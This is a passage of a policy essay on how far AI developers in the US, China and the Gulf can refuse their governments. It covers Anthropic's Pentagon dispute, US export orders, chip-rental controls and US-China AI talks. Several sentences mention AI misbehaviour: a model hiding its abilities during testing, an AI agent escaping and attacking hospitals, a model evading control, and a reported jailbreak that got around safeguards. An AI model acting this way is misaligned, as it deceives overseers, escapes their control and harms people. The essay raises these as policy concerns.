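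Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the changeover. Hegseth barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs were ending their use of its products.

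A company's refusal restrains a government only if the government can't easily buy something similar elsewhere, and Anthropic's competitors made its refusal less effective. OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reports. xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater".

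### The Pentagon's reasons and the replies to them

The Pentagon argues that it is risky to depend on a supplier that might withdraw. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company's leadership had questioned how the military was using its technology. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

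Another argument is democratic, since the president, who commands the armed forces, is elected and Amodei is not. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a system they depend on.

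These are good reasons to choose another supplier but much weaker reasons for a boycott. Anthropic's lawyer said in court that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared that Anthropic would add more restrictions later.

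The California court found little support for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

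### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. The older law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. It also found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its criticism. The Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked but had no power to order the boycott.

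On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to stop it working. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and so shapes what it will do. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

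Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was meant for deception and subversion, not for a supplier that openly enforces its conditions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk being labeled a security threat itself. She seems right about the incentives, whatever the best reading of the statute. Almost every AI developer retrains its models, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could apply the label to any of them that kept a condition it disliked. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors.

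The case was still open in November. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic therefore suffered for its refusal but survived. It told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet investors later valued it at $965 billion. The Clearinghouse also lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, several industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Chinese engineers probably could not support a rival company this way in a lawsuit against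 the People's Liberation Army.

### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic had much less room to resist in its next dispute with the government. On 12 June 2026, three days after it launched Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department sent it a letter restricting exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which was available to fewer users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to these models, wherever that person was. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

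A letter of this kind binds one named company, so officials don't have to publish a general rule or invite comments first. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, Reuters reported in *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Suing would also have been difficult because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the law that companies use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims.

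The government had a plausible reason to act. Another company said it had jailbroken a model, meaning it got around the safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Someone who did that could use the model to break into other people's systems. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that administration officials accused Anthropic of "recklessness". They lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day.

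Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Given the Pentagon dispute, one critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the way it did so here.

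The timing makes that suspicion reasonable, but two facts count against it. The order ended once the safeguards improved, as would be expected if the security concern was real. The government also put pressure on OpenAI, which had cooperated with the Pentagon. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, but it complied.

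### Voluntary access before release

The government has since tried to make such interventions more systematic. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system.

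Officials finished the framework in August but kept it secret. Conner writes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

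There is a good case for testing models early, because attackers can use a dangerous model within hours of its release. The NYU centre welcomes the order's plan for a government benchmark that measures when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and regrets only that the order does not require anyone to use it.

Critics on the left and the right worry about what officials could ask for in return. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The free-market James Madison Institute compares the framework with China's system and warns that a government that controls a laboratory's access to revenue can extract concessions, including limits on speech. Just Security is more confident that the courts would stop any compulsory permit that lacked a legal basis.

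The June letter suggests this confidence is only partly justified. The government doesn't need a permit system if a developer that declines to share a model may receive an export order that is hard to challenge. When the commerce secretary announced Fable 5's return, he said officials had worked to "analyze and approve" it, which is how a licensing authority would describe its job.

American officials' access to models before release still has a different purpose from Chinese filing. Chinese developers must show that their models follow the official line, while no published evidence shows that American officials test chatbots for loyalty to the government. But China publishes its test and the pass marks, so Chinese developers know more about their government's requirements than the American public knows about the US government's.

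### Which matters more, authoritarian rule or state capitalism

The table shows how far companies can refuse in each case.

| | Gulf state companies | Russian developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | No known case against their own state | Can contest a fine, but unlikely to win on security matters | Anthropic sued twice, won once and lost once |
| Speak publicly | No known case | Mainly from abroad | Yes, though Anthropic suffered for it |
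| Move | The owner would have to agree | Yandex's parent left almost everything behind | Legal, but taking a controlled model abroad needs a licence |
| Decline | The ruler would be refusing himself | From a small fine to the loss of the company | Anthropic lost government business but kept its other customers |

State ownership makes surprisingly little difference to whether a Russian company can refuse the state. Sberbank is mostly state-owned and Yandex is not, yet neither can safely oppose the Kremlin on anything important to it. Norway's government owns most of the oil company Equinor, but its managers can safely disagree with ministers. Authoritarian rule therefore seems to be the main limit on a company's ability to refuse. Two Russian companies and a handful of monarchies are a small sample, though, and the Gulf adds little to it because state ownership and authoritarian rule occur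 together there.

Even where the courts are free, state capitalism still affects how much a company loses by refusing the government. OpenAI and xAI wanted the Pentagon's business, and Intel wanted its government grants. A government that is a large customer, a shareholder and the source of export licences can usually get companies to agree without punishing anyone. If more American developers came to depend on the government in this way, fewer would challenge it in court, and they would gradually lose their independence even if no judge ruled against them.

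The right to move gives American companies only limited protection. The Chinese government reversed the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore, and under the US government's June letter, even a conversation between Fable 5 and a foreign employee counted as an export. An American laboratory that wanted to move abroad to escape such an order would need the US government's permission to take its best models.

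Two protections worked for Anthropic. The boycott failed in court because a judge could order the government to produce its records, and the company could wait for a ruling because it had private customers and investors. A smaller developer with the same principles but mostly military revenue might have signed by the deadline. If the September ruling stands, the next such company will also know that openly refusing a contract term can be enough to receive the label.

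## What foreign governments and markets can influence

Like Anthropic, Chinese and Gulf AI companies depend on more than their own governments. They need chip suppliers, customers and shareholders abroad, and foreign governments can use that dependence to put pressure on them. Little of this pressure is meant to help companies resist their own governments. The US government mainly wants to slow China's military use of AI, and it could succeed without making Chinese engineers any freer to refuse an order.

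### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has its strongest influence through chips, because American companies design most of the best ones and China can't yet make equally good ones in large numbers. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 the restriction has also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner.

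A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Officials decide applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are going to an American company. Exporters must report those shipments, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

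Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit.

For a developer, 760 chips is a small number. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same score, using about 2.8 million chip-hours over 57 days. The same training would take about 153 days on 760 chips. A model that needed 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export list, would take about thirty times as much computing as V3, or more than twelve years on 760 chips at the same efficiency.

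A Chinese company could get around the limit by renting a little computing power from each of many data centres. The rule counts data centres as one if they share work over a network, so this would work better for answering users' questions than for training a single large model. The company could also rent through a front company, since the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and someone inspecting the building could not easily tell whether a chip was ranking videos or training a chatbot.

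The United States has also loosened some export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and introduced case-by-case review. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies buy large volumes of advanced chips legally, and also rent and smuggle them.

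### What the chip controls have achieved

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the best American ones at launch. Just before the next release, it would be nine months behind if releases were six months apart and fifteen months behind if they were a year apart.

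The loss is still a forecast. But Moonshot is reportedly considering a share listing in Hong Kong, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much the rule would slow it down.

Other Chinese developers are already behind schedule. Zhipu has delayed GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. The delay began before the new rule could have had much effect. One of the unnamed people partly blamed better American defences against distillation, which here means training a model on the answers of a rival's stronger one, and said the rule could push the release into 2027. Tencent has also said its next model will be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

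Sceptics reply that Chinese developers keep finding ways to get better results from less computing power. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) pointed out in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had built its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the controls then allowed. In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, matches models three or four times its size. Such gains help Chinese companies stay competitive, but they do not cancel the advantage of having more computing power, because American developers can copy most of these methods and apply them to more chips.

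The controls also hurt countries they did not target. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented chips. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 about four weeks later. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres are now looking for American customers. Some of the computing that Chinese developers lose may therefore go to their American rivals.

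Washington also expects these governments to help enforce the rule and threatens import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on American blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

### Whether controls push companies closer to the state

An article in Lawfare argues that tighter export controls strengthen the system they are meant to disrupt. Chinese companies align with the government because they depend on it for resources. If they can't get foreign chips, they need domestic ones, along with public computing centres and cheap electricity. Officials influence who gets these, so companies have more to lose by refusing them.

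An event in 2025 supports the argument. The Cyberspace Administration of China told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies had been testing and ordering it, while the government wanted them to use Chinese chips. They could disagree about this as long as Nvidia's chips were for sale, but an American ban on selling them ends the disagreement in the government's favour.

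But the dependence is much older than the controls. Milhaupt and Zheng described it in 2015, and MERICS's *China's AI development model* notes that technological self-reliance was a goal of China's leaders before the recent restrictions. Beijing also tightened its hold on AI companies in 2026 for other reasons, including the sale of Manus. The controls probably add to the dependence without being its main cause.

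The February 2027 deadline could test Lawfare's argument. If it is right, developers that lose a lot of rented computing should afterwards take more state money and government contracts than developers that already relied on Chinese chips. Washington might still accept this side effect, because a company that is closer to the Party but a year behind may worry American officials less than an independent one at the frontier.

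### Chips for the Gulf

The United States has more influence over Gulf companies because they want American chips and investment. Before Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it was building at home.

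Officials can check whether the chips are still there by reading the companies' reports and visiting the buildings. They could also check remotely by sending a chip a coded message and timing its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies to a server in Dubai within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away, which rules out Shenzhen. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes an expert who thinks that chips able to prove their location would make smuggling negligible.

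A location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A few hundred GB300s, about 1% of G42's allowance, would exceed the new rule's limit, and they could serve a Chinese customer without leaving Abu Dhabi. Inspectors would need customer records to catch this, and some way to tell whether a customer was a front. American cloud companies that run servers in the Gulf can keep these records themselves, which makes them more useful as monitors than an official who visits once a year.

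The conditions that are public mostly concern China. They have led G42 to change its suppliers and investments, which is a substantial achievement, but they do little to limit what the Emirati police may do with AI. Washington could ask for such limits, though the Emirati government invests heavily in American companies and could turn to Huawei for some of its chips.

### Foreign customers and government bans

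Foreign regulators can also put conditions on a company. In February 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from app stores. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions to a company linked to ByteDance without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, changed its privacy policy and let users keep their questions out of its training data. The app was available again by the end of April.

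South Korea succeeded because it asked for something specific that was easy for DeepSeek to do and did not conflict with any Chinese rule. The changes protected Korean users but did nothing for users in China. If a foreign regulator asked DeepSeek to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese, the company would risk its licence in China by complying.

Governments can also refuse to use a company's products. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. The lost revenue was probably small, although a ban may discourage banks and hospitals from using the product too. A ban is hard to enforce against open-weight models, because a ministry may buy software from a local supplier without knowing that it contains a Chinese model. Avoiding that copy would also put no financial pressure on the developer, which earns nothing from it.

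Chinese developers with many paying customers abroad have the most to lose from a scandal. If obeying a demand from their government would drive those customers away, they could have a reason to resist it, or at least to argue against it in private. This is the nearest thing in China to the protection that Anthropic got from its private business. But a secret demand for data would not drive foreign customers away, because they would never hear of it.

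### What listing in Hong Kong reveals

A company that sells shares in Hong Kong has to publish audited accounts, name its large shareholders and promptly disclose news likely to affect its share price. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed there in January 2026. WireScreen could take the state's stake in Zhipu from the listing prospectus, but had to trace the state's stake in Moonshot through funds. MiniMax's full group register is public because it listed through its foreign holding company.

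These disclosure duties protect investors, so they cover safety only where it affects the share price. A company would have to announce that its AI agent had broken into a bank, but it might not have to announce that a model had hidden its abilities during an internal test. Investors in Hong Kong can't bring American-style class actions, so companies have one less reason to err on the side of disclosing too much.

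Beijing also controls which companies can list and what they disclose. Since 2023, mainland companies have had to file foreign and Hong Kong listings with China's securities regulator, and they need approval before giving bankers or auditors documents that contain state secrets. DeepSeek is expected to list in Shanghai instead, where the regulator answers to the same leaders as the rest of the state.

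It is too early to say whether a stock market listing makes developers more open about dangerous models. MiniMax reported its M4 model's dangerous abilities after listing, but DeepSeek, which had no public shareholders, published an outside assessment.

### American restriction lists

The United States also names particular companies. Several government lists do this, and they have different effects.

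| List | Who keeps it | What it does | Chinese AI companies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Suppliers need a licence to send the company American technology | Zhipu, SenseTime, Megvii and the chip designer Cambricon |
| Section 1260H list | Defense Department | Names the company as a Chinese military company and bars it from defence contracts | Alibaba and Baidu, since June 2026 |
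| Investment restrictions | Treasury | Americans may not buy the company's publicly traded shares | SenseTime and Megvii |

The lists mostly target companies for what they do rather than for their ties to the Party. Twelve of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI whom WireScreen examined worked at an organisation on one of these lists in February 2025. Only one of those twelve was an identified Party member.

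Being on the US Entity List can harm a company without putting it out of business. The United States added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, but a year later the company sold shares in Hong Kong and remained one of China's leading developers. It could still rent chips, hire engineers and raise money from investors outside the United States. A company can also avoid the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary that isn't on the list. In September 2025 Washington tried to stop this by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, which added more than 20,000 companies, according to The Wire China's *A Really Powerful Tool* (2025).

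China retaliated against that extension in October 2025 by announcing sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both the extension and the controls for a year. How far American restrictions can go therefore depends partly on what China can withhold in return.

A company on a sanctions or export control list also needs a reason to change. Greek shipping firms that stop carrying Iranian oil can hope to get off an American sanctions list. A facial recognition company on the Entity List for its work with the Chinese police would have to give up that work, offend its largest customer and then persuade American officials that it had stopped. Few companies would try, so the lists work better for denying companies technology than for changing their behaviour.

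### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China talked about AI throughout 2026 while putting pressure on each other. In July, American allegations that Moonshot had copied abilities from American models and used restricted Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3 threatened the two countries' cooperation on AI, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026). The talks continued, and after a summit in September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month.

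Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the result differently. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

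The two versions would create different obligations. China's wording covers all AI, from chatbots to AI that runs power grids, but it is too general to break. Bessent's is narrower and more demanding. An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles faster than a person could react would violate a strict reading of it, and both countries have such weapons. A person who approves hundreds of targets a day at a glance, much as Israeli analysts did with Lavender, might satisfy it on paper.

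Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made more progress on a narrower question when they met in Lima in November 2024. Although neither side could inspect the other's systems, both governments' written accounts of the meeting affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A channel for reporting incidents needs even less trust, because a warning can be useful to the country that sends it. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and was attacking American hospitals, Beijing would want Washington to know that it was an accident. But the channel only works if the other side answers, and Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request for a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Beijing also can't report what local officials hide from it, as officials in Wuhan did early in the COVID-19 outbreak.

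Chesterman is pessimistic about going further without a disaster. He argues that major changes in international institutions have followed crises, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. His main counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. That treaty had a clear scientific consensus behind it, which AI lacks.

### What outsiders can verify

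Some promises are much easier to check than others. Satellites can photograph the land, power lines and cooling equipment that a large data centre needs, and anyone can test a model with open weights. But people abroad cannot see what a developer found in its private tests, and an army could remove a human from a targeting system with a software update that left no outward trace.

A promise is hardest to verify when the company and the state both want to hide the same thing. A Chinese employee who told a foreigner that a developer had broken an agreement might violate secrecy laws. American inspectors can't easily visit either, because they need the Chinese commerce ministry's help to check how a buyer uses American goods.

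The conditions on H200 sales have this problem. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a Chinese buyer that rents out the chips must screen its customers and keep out anyone on an American blacklist. But if a Chinese intelligence agency demanded access, the National Intelligence Law would require the buyer to help and keep it secret. The buyer could not obey both governments, and only the Chinese government could imprison its managers.

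Pressure can also make verification harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to American sanctions, and that in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers. The study couldn't prove that sanctions caused the secrecy. Outsiders could still identify some Chinese systems, and the number the study found fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024.

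### Whether pressure or cooperation works better

The argument for pressure is that it doesn't depend on trust. Chinese developers can't train models on chips they never receive, whatever Chinese officials promise and whether or not anyone in China is free to complain. The delays at Zhipu and Tencent, along with Moonshot's forecast, are fairly good evidence that less access to computing and American models slows Chinese developers down. Slower development also gives other countries more time to prepare for dangerous models. But none of this evidence suggests that pressure has made Chinese companies safer or better able to refuse the state. Asia Society heard in Shanghai that companies short of chips cut back on safety testing.

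Supporters of cooperation argue that outsiders can't see when a Chinese developer's model begins to evade control, and no export rule can make the developer report it. China's leaders have their own reasons to fear such a system, so they might share a warning that they would never give up under threat. So far the evidence that they would share one is mostly promises. No public report describes either government using the incident channel, and the agreement that Bessent described still isn't in writing.

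Governments can combine chip controls with warnings about accidents, as the United States and China did in 2026, because the two mostly concern different things. They conflict when a government can use a company's accident report to punish that company. A Chinese developer that admitted its model had broken into foreign computers, for example, would give Washington a reason to put the developer on the Entity List.

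Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. An AI incident channel could have a similar rule, under which neither government would use a report as grounds for sanctions. The rule would have to exclude criminal acts and deliberate attacks, as the aviation rule does, and the two governments would probably argue about which incidents were deliberate.
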